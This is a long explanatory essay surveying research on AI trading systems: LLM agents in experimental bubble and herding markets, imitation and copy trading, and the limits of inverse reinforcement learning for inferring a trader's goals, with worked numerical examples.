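| US (Dow Jones) | 54.0% | 42.5% | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| UK (FTSE 100) | 64.2% | 43.9% | 32.3% | 8.6% |
| India (Sensex) | 34.1% | 23.2% | 21.4% | 16.1% |
| Taiwan (TAIEX) | 106.8% | 95.4% | 66.5% | 51.4% |

Orra and colleagues also removed parts of the program one at a time and repeated the US test. Without the imitation stage, the return fell from 54.0% to 33.5%. With imitation but no training for profit, it was 42.4%, more than any of the experts' strategies earned alone. Most of that advantage seems to come from imitating several experts. A version that imitated only the best expert returned 27.2%, and one that sampled equally from all five returned 46.4%. The safety rule added little to the return, but without it the largest fall from a peak was 26% instead of 18%.

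The returns varied little when the researchers repeated the training, by about two percentage points in the US market. But every repetition was tested on the same 21 months of prices, and all four markets rose in that period. The US Sharpe ratios of the new program and its closest rival were 1.47 and 1.41, which are too close to show which is better in so short a test. The study gives reasonable evidence that imitation is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but little evidence about copying a person whose reasons are unknown, because the experts' rules were already fully written down.

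### A day trader's imitation of himself

Bloomberg Law's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) describes how Jake Nesler, a 29-year-old software engineer in Pennsylvania, trained a bot on his own trading instincts after wearing himself out trading options around his day job. In the bot's first week, Nvidia's shares jumped after an earnings report. The bot did not chase the rise. Chasing it would have cost an estimated $10,000 that week.

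The bot runs on Claude, so Nesler probably taught it through written instructions and examples instead of training a new network on his trades. This makes the Nvidia decision hard to interpret. The bot may have applied one of his rules, but a cautious language model might have stayed out of a sudden rally even without that rule.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. According to NiftyTrader, the bot kept choosing large, stable companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to make riskier trades that suited him. He had passed on some of his methods but apparently not his appetite for risk. *AI bot beats S&P 500 returns* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the bot gained 7% in 30 days, while the index gained 4.5%. A month is far too short to show skill, and if Nesler was overriding the bot during that time, the result is partly his. In prediction markets, where people bet on future events,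 the bot quickly lost its whole deposit, and ForkLog reports that Nesler does not yet trust it with real assets.

### Do language models trade like people?

A language model learns to imitate people by predicting text they wrote, but nobody chose those writers for their expertise. The text includes forum posts by excited speculators as well as textbooks that explain how to value a share. A model could therefore learn to chase rising prices or to calculate what a share is worth.

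*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a version of the bubble experiment where the fundamental value stays at 14. Each share pays an average of 0.7 per period, cash earns 5% interest, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. Since 0.7 is 5% of 14, shares bought at that price earn the same average return as cash. Each AI market contained 20 copies of one model, and the researchers ran 19 markets with people for comparison.

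The typical gap between price and value was about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 with GPT-4o. In the human markets, the gap for the average price was about 21, more than the share was worth. The paper therefore calls language models generally "textbook-rational", but it classifies only those two of the six models that way. Grok-2, Mistral Large and GPT-3.5 behaved more like people, though their errors were much smaller. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price fell well below 14.

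Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran almost the same market with 14 models and got worse pricing from the same two, with a typical gap of 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 for GPT-4o. The models had the share's value, because the prompt states that it is exactly 14 at all times.

The market lasted 20 periods instead of 30, and the prompt wording or model versions may also have differed. Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, so one unusual run could have affected their figures. Neither paper isolates the cause, but a model's name is evidently not enough to predict how it will trade.

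Differences between models were even larger. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, Llama 3.1 missed the value by about 10.7, and the newer Llama 3.3, with the same number of parameters, missed by 0.2. DeepSeek V3 was almost exactly right. All these models date from 2024 or the first part of 2025, and the pattern may not hold for later ones.

### Human biases in the models' trades

Ouyang and Sui looked for the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. An agent whose shares were worth more than it had paid for them was about four percentage points more likely to be a net seller. The difference was still about three points after the researchers accounted for the agents' price forecasts.

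This may partly reflect good judgement. The agents received their first shares free, and the researchers set the purchase price at 14. An agent that had bought no others therefore counted as having a gain whenever the price was above 14, which is exactly when the shares were overpriced and selling made sense. Comparing agents that bought at different prices in the same market would be more informative.

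There is stronger evidence that the agents expected recent price movements to continue. When the latest return was ten percentage points higher, the agents raised their forecast for the next ten periods by about four points, although nothing about the share had changed. Their forecasts also influenced their orders more strongly than stated beliefs usually influence the orders of human investors. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it asked for a forecast immediately before the order, and a language model's next words depend heavily on what it has just written.

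Ouyang and Sui then gave every agent in the market added instructions about following trends. The average price seems to have been about 17 without these instructions (the paper does not label the unit). It was about 22 when the instructions encouraged following trends and about 15.4 when they discouraged it. The researchers suggest that regulators could require such "cognitive guardrails" in the prompts of trading systems.

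However, telling the agents to be more averse to losses brought the average price down to 14.1, closer to the true value than any of the instructions against bias did. This instruction strengthened a bias that happened to push prices toward the true value. A regulator adopting this proposal would have to know whether a market was overpriced or underpriced before choosing an instruction, but the fundamental value is not known in real markets.

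### When following others pays

The other April 2026 study used a market in which participants only forecast prices. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave six agents 50 periods and calculated each price from the average of their forecasts:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents predict 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If all six predict 300, the price is about 289, so their forecasts are nearly accurate even though they are far above the fundamental value. Agents earn money for accurate forecasts and nothing if they miss by more than 7. An agent who keeps predicting 60 while the others push the price to 289 therefore earns nothing, despite predicting the fundamental value correctly.

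Of the 15 models tested, five produced bubbles, including o3-mini and Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. The other seven produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made systematically biased forecasts. In the original experiment with people, five of six groups produced a bubble.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model is capable enough to project an accelerating trend but not capable enough to settle on the fundamental value. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its bubbles disappeared. Markets could therefore become less stable before they become more stable as models get better at reasoning.

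Capable models did not always stabilise a mixed market. The researchers ran one market 50 times with six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of the runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

They also placed one capable model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash began by predicting 60, but when this earned little, it switched to predicting the others' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for each Qwen agent. GPT-5 Mini also started to follow the trend but made some more cautious forecasts too. It earned 320, while the Qwen agents in its markets earned 406.

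The two models also affected the market differently. Bubbles took about six periods to form and another six to fall by half when Gemini 3 Flash was present, compared with about nine periods for each stage with GPT-5 Mini. Gemini 3 Flash made more money by anticipating the others, and this made the market less stable.

However, Gemini 3 Flash had an advantage, since its written reasoning sometimes included the price formula, which was not in the prompt. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models about the instructions, several identified the original experiment or gave its main result. All three models that stayed near 60 showed signs of this, so their sensible pricing may be partly due to descriptions of the experiment in their training data. This cannot fully explain the result, because o3 also identified the experiment but still produced bubbles.

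### Less herding than professionals

Herding means following other traders against one's own information. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Traders act in turn and see earlier trades. A market maker raises the price after someone buys and lowers it after someone sells.

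In the main version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so the best policy is always to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Four language models did this in 61% of decisions on average, compared with 46% for the professionals. The models never sold on a good signal and bought on a bad one, while the professionals did so in about 3% of decisions. When the models ignored their signals in this version, they traded against the crowd.

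The models' explanations show why. After one purchase and four sales, the price had fallen to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal calculated that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, valued it at 30 and bought it. If it had also treated the earlier sales as evidence, it would have valued the asset at about 7. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the models based the value on the private signal alone, which is the same mistake made by the theoretical investors who never learn from prices.

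In another version of the experiment, the market maker thinks there is probably no news, so the price moves slowly and herding is sometimes profitable. After two purchases, for example, the price is only about 58, while the asset is worth about 69 even to a trader with a bad signal. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and never herded, although herding was the best choice more than a third of the time. Hansen and Lee classify trading on one's own signal as rational, so the models score highly here partly because they ignored useful information.

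When the prompt told the models that herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of all decisions, and their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A real firm could not write such a prompt, since it would not know when herding was optimal. But it might instruct its models to pay more attention to other traders, which could raise the low rate of herding.

Changing the colours of the signals showed that the models were not simply calculating. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, even though the instructions explained the colours. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was hardly affected, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Telling the agents to act like typical humans, driven partly by greed and fear, made little difference.

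These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the markets reward different things. In the Federal Reserve experiment, a trader's profit depends on the asset's true value, and nobody can resell the asset. In Saxena and colleagues' market, profit depends only on predicting a price that the other participants' forecasts determine. The other two experiments fall in between, because an agent can either hold a share until the experimenters buy it back or sell it earlier to someone more optimistic. A model that calculates values from the numbers in its prompt will do well in the first market and poorly in the second, unless it infers that following the others is more profitable.

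Language models could all trade the same way without herding in this sense, much as programs that learn from the same prices do in theory. According to the McCombs School of Business commentary, research by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that agents built on similar models react alike to similar news. The Federal Reserve experiment could not detect this because it gave each agent its own signal.

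### Copying other people's trades

Some online brokers let customers copy another trader automatically. A customer chooses a trader from a ranking and sets aside some money, and the platform repeats that trader's orders in proportion. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2020) studied how this affects risk-taking in an experimental asset market. Participants took more risk when they could see how successful others had been, and even more when they could copy them directly. The researchers conclude that copy trading leads to excessive risk-taking.

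Rankings alone could produce this effect, even if nobody has any skill. Suppose 100 traders each have an even chance of winning or losing every month. Half are cautious and gain or lose 2%, while the other half are bold and gain or lose 20%. After a month, about 25 bold traders share the top of the ranking with a gain of 20%. Anyone who copies a leader is copying a bold trader, who has an even chance of losing 20% the next month.

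AI accounts would have the same problem. A customer who relied on the ranking from Alpha Arena's first season would have copied Qwen, the boldest trader, just before it lost heavily in the next season.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people choose whether to copy an AI account. Researchers could easily run one by showing all participants the same trading records and telling half of them that an AI system made the trades. They could also show some participants the stated reasons for each trade. An AI system can give reasons for every order, which few human traders would do, but a persuasive explanation might only make people more confident in copying a lucky account.

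Copying a leader without knowing the reasons for the trades can still be worthwhile, because the copier profits if the leader has a good private signal. The copier can also spread her money over several leaders, which reduces the damage if one of them was merely lucky. In Orra and colleagues' US test, imitating five strategies worked much better than imitating one.

A trader who copies a leader will usually earn less than the leader, because she trades later. Suppose the leader buys a share at $10.00 that will soon be worth $10.30. If the copiers' orders push the price up to $10.20 before they are filled, the leader gains 30 cents a share and the copiers gain 10 cents, before fees. A leader with many copiers can also profit by buying first and selling to them, whether or not the share is a good investment. This is one reason a trader might welcome copiers, although firms with valuable strategies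 usually try to keep those strategies secret.

The copier also has little basis for deciding when to sell. If a leader has bought a bank's shares because she expects interest rates to rise, someone who knows her reason can sell when the central bank announces a cut. A copier who doesn't know it has to wait for her to sell, and may misunderstand the trade if it is only half of a larger one. The leader might have bet against another bank elsewhere, so a fall in the whole banking sector would cost her little, while the copier would bear the full loss.

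## Inferring a trader's goal from its trades

A copier who knew why a leader had bought a bank's shares could work out when to sell them. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover such reasons by searching for a reward that would make the recorded trades sensible. Unlike a behavioural clone, an observer who had found the right reward could predict what the trader would do in a different market. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a main advantage of the method. This advantage depends on finding the right reward, and many wrong rewards can fit the same trades.

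### From recorded trades to a reward

The observer first describes trading in reinforcement learning terms, as states, actions and a reward for each action in each state. A state might combine the balance of buy and sell orders with the number of contracts the trader holds. She also needs transition probabilities, the chances of reaching each possible next state after an action in the current one. She assumes that the trader wants the highest total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting a little less.

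*Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) describes a market-making program whose reward at each step is the change in its account's value, minus a penalty for the inventory it holds. The account is valued as if the program closed its position at the quoted prices. For example, if the account gains $50 while the program holds 200 shares, and the penalty is five cents a share, the reward is 40. Outsiders may see the program's orders, but they don't see this formula.

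An observer might begin by guessing a reward with no penalty for holding large positions. She works out the best policy under that guess and compares it with the program's recorded actions. If the policy builds up large positions but the program nearly always sells them off within minutes, she adds a penalty and tries again. She stops when the predicted actions match the recorded ones.

The search also needs a rule for choosing among rewards, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good and so fits any record. Ng and Russell (2000), who formally introduced the problem, chose the reward under which the recorded actions are better than the next best ones by the largest margin. Their linear method assumes that a trader always does the same thing in the same state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) drops this assumption. Its method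 treats the actions a trader takes in a state as better than the ones she doesn't take there. It also assumes that similar states have similar rewards, so it can estimate rewards for states with few records.

### Recognising accounts in a futures market

Yang, Qiao and colleagues tried both methods on real orders in *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*. Their data covered a month of trading in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on the US share index. The paper dates the data to October 2012, but the trading days match the calendar for 2010. Unlike a public order book, the data include the account behind every order, change and cancellation.

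About 10,000 accounts traded on a typical day. In earlier work, Kirilenko and others sorted such accounts into six classes by simple rules. Fundamental buyers end the day with net purchases of more than 15% of their trading volume, and fundamental sellers with net sales of that size. Small traders trade no more than nine contracts. High-frequency traders and intermediaries both keep their holdings low, but high-frequency traders trade far more. All other accounts are opportunistic traders. Under these rules, only 36% of about 120 busy accounts stayed in the same class for all four weeks.

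Yang and colleagues described each moment by five variables: the account's holdings, and the imbalance between buy and sell orders at four different distances from the current price. Each variable could be low, neutral or high, giving 3⁵ = 243 states. An account could place or cancel an order in one of ten price ranges, or send a market order. A variable counted as low or high only if it was at least about two standard deviations from its average. If the variables followed independent normal distributions, all five would be neutral about 77% of the time, so a month of records would contain little information about how an account behaves in unusual conditions.

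For the ten busiest accounts, the researchers took 80 two-hour samples and inferred a reward from each. They then trained a classifier to decide which of two accounts a reward came from. It was right 96.5% of the time on average with Qiao and Beling's method, but 60.4% of the time with the linear method, which is not much better than guessing.

Picking one account out of ten is harder than choosing between two. If the classifier made nine independent comparisons, each with a 96.5% chance of being right, the correct account would win all nine only about 73% of the time. The 96.5% may also be too high. Each day's two morning samples shared an hour of trading, as did its two afternoon samples, and the researchers split the samples at random into training and test sets, so the same hour could appear in both. Randomly chosen test days inflated scores in Everesteer's tests in much the same way.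 The linear method had the same overlap and still did badly, so the overlap can't explain the whole result. A test on later weeks would show how much it mattered.

The study also sorted the ten accounts by type. Their true types were unknown, so the researchers judged by eye, from each account's daily volume and end-of-day position, that three were opportunistic traders and seven were high-frequency traders. The rewards from Qiao and Beling's method produced the same division, while the linear rewards and the simple rules each missed one of the three opportunistic traders. This is a weak test, because the visual judgement relied on much the same quantities as the rules the researchers wanted to improve on. Some accounts also switched groups for a few hours, which suggests that any fixed label would sometimes be wrong.

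### Recognising a strategy without explaining it

Yang and colleagues use inferred rewards as inputs to a classifier that identifies traders, and do not interpret the rewards themselves. An inferred reward can be wrong and still identify a trader, provided the method makes the same mistake each time. Yang and colleagues do not report how well a classifier would do if given the raw frequencies of each action in each state instead, which would show whether inferring a reward added anything.

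Rucker and colleagues could at least check their labels, because they simulated 36 battles in which one side assaulted, flanked or fell back. They found that the inferred rewards could reveal which strategy that side had used. But a label such as "assault" describes how a force fights rather than its goal, since a force might assault to win quickly or to draw attention away from somewhere else.

A regulator could use a fingerprint to check whether a banned trader has returned under another name, without knowing the trader's goal. But to decide whether a large sell order was an attempt to mislead other traders, the regulator needs to know what the order was for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction. An inferred reward can be wrong and still be good enough for imitation, but someone who wants to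 understand a trader's motives needs one that matches them.

Recent trading research often does not address the second problem. Orra and colleagues note that modern methods often avoid recovering a reward explicitly. The adversarial imitation stage of their program is an example.

### Tests in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, researchers can give a trader a reward and check what another program infers from its trades. Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, built a very small order book with one price on each side. An expert program traded against three simpler ones for up to five steps. In one version, its reward was the number of orders it managed to match. In the other, the reward was

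1 − exp(−α · (orders matched − β · size of inventory))

where α and β set how averse the program is to risk. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, matching three orders earns 0.95 with an inventory of zero but only 0.63 with an inventory of four.

The researchers compared three methods, using between 512 and 16,384 recorded episodes. All three did fairly well with the simple reward. With the exponential reward, the method that assumed a linear formula did clearly worse than the other two, one of which used Gaussian processes and the other a neural network. The neural network did best when there were many episodes.

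Roa-Vicens and colleagues know the true reward, so they can measure how much a wrong inference reduces it. They work out the best policy under the inferred reward, let it trade, and compare the true reward it earns with the expert's. With real market data, they could only measure how well the predicted actions match the recorded ones. They do not score the methods by how closely the inferred reward matches the true one, because different rewards could have produced the same trades.

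Their own simulation shows how this can happen. The simple reward does not penalize inventory, but an episode ends if the expert program's inventory exceeds five units, and the program then earns nothing more. The program therefore has a reason to avoid large positions. Someone who did not know about the cut-off might conclude that it was averse to risk.

Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces of the limit order book*, used a more realistic market. They trained a neural network on 60 days of order-book data for shares in the Chinese company Tencent to simulate how the book changes. They then trained three expert programs in the simulator and recorded their trades. One method inferred a reward and a policy from the records, while a pure imitation method learned only a policy. The researchers tested both methods on data from the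 following month.

| Method used to train the expert | Expert's return | With an inferred reward | With pure imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 5,047 | 2,433 (48%) | 1,563 (31%) |
| Deep Q-learning | 4,177 | 2,151 (51%) | 1,575 (38%) |
| Policy gradient | 1,483 | 1,268 (85%) | 1,029 (69%) |

Inferring a reward helped in all three cases, but the results fell far short of the two stronger experts. The researchers attribute the advantage to rewards that stay valid when the market changes. This is plausible, but the table shows how much the policies earned, and the paper does not compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

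### Why many rewards fit the same trades

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given set of choices. They assume the trader chooses with some randomness. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the trader expects after taking action a in state s. The trader takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/L), as the AI traders in Dou and colleagues' model did. A larger L makes the choices noisier.

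Let v(s) be the value of being in state s, meaning the total reward the trader expects from then on, plus a bonus for randomness that the model includes. Reward in the next period counts g times as much as reward now. The expected total is therefore

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + g · E[v(next state)]

where E stands for the average over possible next states. In this model, the probability of choosing the action is

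p(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s)) / L)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = L · ln p(a|s) + v(s) − g · E[v(next state)]

With enough records, the observer can estimate p and the transition probabilities, but she cannot observe v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that whatever values she chooses for v, the resulting reward reproduces the recorded choices perfectly. This holds even if she knows p exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot help.

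Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns only n × (k − 1) numbers, which leaves one unknown per state. In a model with 243 states, like the one for the futures market, the observer would have to choose 243 numbers without any evidence from the trades.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and designers even use it. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) adds terms to its program's reward that speed up learning without changing the best policy. With this technique, called potential-based reward shaping, a program gains points for reaching a promising state and loses them when it leaves. Two firms could use different rewards of this kind and end up with the same trading program. An observer who inferred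 the wrong version would still predict the trades correctly, because these terms leave the best policy unchanged in every market.

### A trader who may or may not fear a crisis

Other rewards fit a trader's behaviour in one market but lead to different behaviour in another. Consider a trader in a calm market who can hold a position for one period or sell it. Holding carries a 10% risk of entering a permanent stressed state. Selling avoids that risk for the period, and the trader faces the same choice in the next. In the records, the trader holds half the time and sells half the time. Let L be 1 and g be 0.9, and set the value of the calm state to 0.

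One possibility is an indifferent trader, to whom stress is harmless, so the value of stress is also 0. The formula then gives both actions a reward of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The negative numbers do not mean that the trader is losing money, because only the difference between the rewards matters here.

A cautious trader might instead give the stressed state a value of −10. This would be the case if stress cost one point in every period from then on, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … adds up to 10. The reward for selling is still −0.69. The reward for holding is

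−0.69 − 0.9 × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10)) = 0.21

The cautious trader gets 0.9 more for holding, which exactly makes up for the risk. She therefore also sells half the time.

Now suppose the risk rises to 50%, while the rewards for holding and selling stay the same. Nothing changes for the indifferent trader, who still sells half the time. For the cautious trader, even the calm state is now worse, because it so often leads to stress. Solving the equations again gives it a value of about −4.80. The expected totals are then

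- holding: 0.21 + 0.9 × (0.5 × (−4.80) + 0.5 × (−10)) = −6.45
- selling: −0.69 + 0.9 × (−4.80) = −5.01

The difference of 1.44 makes selling about 4.2 times as likely as holding, so the cautious trader sells about 81% of the time. Other values for the stressed state fit the calm records just as well:

| Value of the stressed state | Reward for holding | Reward for selling | Share of sales at 10% risk | Share of sales at 50% risk |
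|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −1.59 | −0.69 | 50% | 28% |
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| −10 | 0.21 | −0.69 | 50% | 81% |
| −20 | 1.11 | −0.69 | 50% | 98% |

The first row could describe a fund that has bought insurance against a crash and would profit from one. A supervisor with records only from calm markets could not distinguish it from a fund that would rush to sell. The kind of score that Roa-Vicens and colleagues use would not reveal the difference either, because all of these rewards lead to the same policy at a risk of 10%, so none of them loses anything there.

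The 81% prediction applies only if the payment for holding stays at 0.9, but investors usually demand more for holding a riskier asset. If the payment rose fivefold along with the risk, the cautious trader would again sell half the time. An observer therefore needs to know how the rewards respond to the market, as well as what they were on calm days.

### Assumptions that hide the problem

An inverse reinforcement learning program always returns an answer because its designers have given it some way to choose among the rewards that fit the trades. The linear method, for example, assumes that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. In the two-state example, holding and selling would then have to earn the same, so stress would appear harmless. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that many other methods tacitly assume that the trader has no concern for future states, which would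 also make stress appear harmless. In both cases, this reassuring conclusion would come from the assumption rather than the trades.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one representative reward by an explicit least-squares rule and proves how errors in the estimated policy affect that reward. Researchers who use the rule can say precisely what they are estimating, but the representative reward may not be the trader's own.

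The observer must also assume how goals lead to choices, and that assumption may be wrong. Most methods assume that people choose almost optimally, with some random error. Skalse and Abate note that real people often avoid risk and discount the future in less regular ways. They also cite research by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong assumption about which actions were available was sometimes catastrophic for the inference. For example, an observer might see that a fund never bets on falling prices and conclude that it is optimistic, when its rules forbid such bets.

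According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that trying to learn from the same record both a person's goals and how she makes choices always allows some useless solutions. For example, a trader who keeps losing money may be trying to make a profit but trading badly, or she may be losing money on purpose. Most observers would immediately reject the second explanation, but they would be relying on what they already know about traders rather than on her trades.

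### Watching the trader in more than one market

Observing the trader under different conditions can resolve much of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing it in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify the reward, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. The observer must know the trader's policy in both environments, and the reward must be the same. In the two-state example, seeing how often the trader sells at a risk of 50% would resolve the ambiguity.

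The two environments have to differ in the right way. Watching the trader in a second market that also had a 10% risk, for example, would add no information about its goal. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition under which more than one reward still fits the trader's behavior in both environments.

Small differences help in theory, but detecting them takes a lot of data. If the risk rose only from 10% to 11%, the cautious trader would sell about 51.5% of the time. An observer would need more than 4,000 independent decisions to distinguish this from 50% at two standard errors. At a risk of 50%, about a dozen decisions would be enough. The most informative records therefore come from severe crises, which are rare, and if a firm retrains its system between crises, the records no longer describe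 the same trader.

Deadlines can provide variation without a crisis. Suppose the trader must stop after a fixed number of periods, and the final state brings no further gain or loss. In the last period, stress can no longer do any harm, so the cautious trader holds about 71% of the time to collect the payment for holding. The indifferent trader still holds half the time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give conditions under which an observer can identify the reward this way if she knows what the final state is worth to the trader. Many high-frequency traders close their positions before the end of the day. But a fund that keeps its shares overnight still cares about what happens the next morning, and an observer who assumed otherwise would misread its last trades.

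### Testing a copy under stress

A firm that owns a trading program can run a copy in a simulated market, raise the risk to 50% and count the sales, without waiting for a crisis. This costs little compared with a real loss, but if the simulated prices do not react to the program's own selling, the simulation may show an orderly exit that would be impossible in a real crash.

It matters whether the researchers test the program itself or a model of it. Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the rewards inferred from real accounts to simulate how the strategies would interact in a stressed market. If those rewards came from records of calm markets, the simulation could not remove the ambiguity, because the simulated trader would sell 50% or 81% of the time depending on which reward the method happened to select.

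*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for building simulated traders, which it describes as untested. The procedure combines behavioural cloning with inverse reinforcement learning and ends with tests in stressed and unusually volatile periods. One check is whether bots meant to be loss-averse do avoid losses. Passing it would show that the bots behave plausibly, but showing that the inferred rewards are right would require comparing the bots' behaviour with that of real traders in stressed or volatile periods.

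Testing the actual program also shows whether it responds to a change in risk, which its reward alone would not reveal. The cautious trader sells more because she knows that the risk has risen and recalculates her best policy. A program with fixed settings and no information about the risk would keep selling half the time, even if it had the same reward as the cautious trader. To predict what the program will do tomorrow, a supervisor should test it as it is. Its reward is a better guide to how it might trade after more training.

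None of this is possible with a competitor's program, because the firm would need a copy. No one can copy a human trader either. A firm could put its own traders through a simulated crisis, but they would know that no real money was at stake.

### Looking inside the program

Anyone with full access to a program can often read its reward in the code instead of inferring it. *Zero-shot adaptation to order book dynamics* (2026) describes a market-making system designed around an explicit list of weights, including one on its inventory q and another on q². Together, these two are equivalent to a penalty of λ(q − θ)², where θ is the inventory the system aims for. The weight on q is 2λθ and the weight on q² is −λ. If the weights are 4 and −0.02, then λ is 0.02 and θ is 4/0.04, or 100 units.

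The system keeps re-estimating these weights from recent data, so a supervisor who reads them one day might find a different target the next. The reward also shows only what the designers trained the program to pursue, and a program that learned badly may do something else.

A supervisor who doesn't have the program's written reward can still calculate the reward from its policy if she can look up the value, v, that the program gives to each state. The ambiguity in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's formula comes entirely from not knowing v. Looking up these values is fairly easy when the program stores them in a small table. In a large neural network, she may first have to work out what the numbers inside it represent.

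The main difficulty is getting access to the necessary information. Halperin and Feldshteyn (2018), in *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading*, note that even modelling an individual trader from its actions requires the trader's private records, which regulators might be able to obtain. Firms have even more reason to protect their code, since a competitor who learned a program's target inventory could trade against it. Even full access may not reveal much about how a program evaluates a crisis. If its training never included a stressed market, the value it assigns to that state may be the number its designers started it with.

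## How trading firms make sense of their own models

A trading firm has its own program's code and training data and can run a copy at any time, so it doesn't have to infer the program's goals from the orders it places, as an outsider does. Yet many people who work with learning systems can't explain why those systems trade as they do. Sociologists have visited trading rooms and interviewed managers, traders and quants (the quantitative analysts who build the models) to study how they cope with this.

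### Less uncertainty about the market, more about the model

Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, drew on 182 interviews, including 45 with people who applied machine learning to investment, trading or risk. They argue that a model absorbs uncertainty about the market by turning noisy data into something people can act on. But it also creates uncertainty about the model itself, which they call critical model uncertainty, because nobody can say how the model reached its conclusion.

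One example is a clearing bank, which settles its clients' trades and lends them money to hold positions. Its risk team already used a statistical model to estimate how much each client might lose by the next day, but that model would not detect a breakdown in a client's trading program. The team therefore added a neural network to detect trading unlike the client's past behaviour. If a client normally trades once a second and suddenly makes 10,000 trades in a second, the head of the team wants to phone and ask whether the client has changed its strategy.

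The network's opacity does little harm here, because the client can supply the reason and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary phone call. A firm that lets a neural network trade has nobody to ask for the reason, and a mistake costs it money. A quant at a large British hedge fund described a model that had done well in ten years of backtests and was the best the team had built. Senior management refused to use it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from.

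The fund never traded the model, so the interview cannot show whether management rejected a good strategy or a bad one. Ten good years in a backtest are weaker evidence than they seem. If a team tests 1,000 unrelated strategies that are all worthless, the luckiest will typically have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1 over ten years. Choosing that strategy would be a form of overfitting, in which a model or its designers mistake random noise for a pattern. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning users mentioned overfitting as a risk.

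### Why quants prefer simple models

Many quants keep their models simple. In *The virtue of simplicity*, Hansen (2020) found that they like Ockham's razor, the principle of not adding needless complications. They don't expect to explain every detail of a learning system. When they say they have a "feel" for a model, they mean that they understand its basic logic and can interpret its output.

Simple models such as linear regression are easier to make sense of. If a regression lowers its forecast for a share by 0.1 percentage points whenever interest rates rise by one point, it will do so in a calm market and in a crash. In a neural network, the effect of the same rise may depend on every other input, so someone who has checked it in a calm market still doesn't know what it will be in a crash. A quant at an American hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that nobody can keep track of a network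 with ten or more layers, and expected regression to remain in use for this reason.

Simple models have drawbacks. A former portfolio manager said that a model should be clear enough to show its basic logic but complex enough that rivals cannot easily copy it. A team can also overfit with simple rules if it tests 1,000 of them and keeps the best one.

Simple models may also be popular because the managers who control the money will approve them. The American quant said that traders never put money on a model they don't understand, and that many have forgotten the mathematics they once knew. The interviews do not compare the profits of simple and complex models, so they cannot show whether simple models make more money.

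Some firms commit entirely to complex models, and the people building them may have little interest in financial theory. For *The end of theory?* (2026), Svetlova and Arnoldi interviewed 22 people across the financial industry. A developer at a large investment bank, trained in computer science, knew none of the traditional financial models. Svetlova and Arnoldi expect this way of working to spread, partly because relying on a system's output is quicker than questioning it. They also cite a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 34% of firms reported a complete understanding of the AI they used and 46% a partial one. The survey covered all uses of AI, so the figures for trading systems alone could differ.

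### Delegating to a system that finds its own strategies

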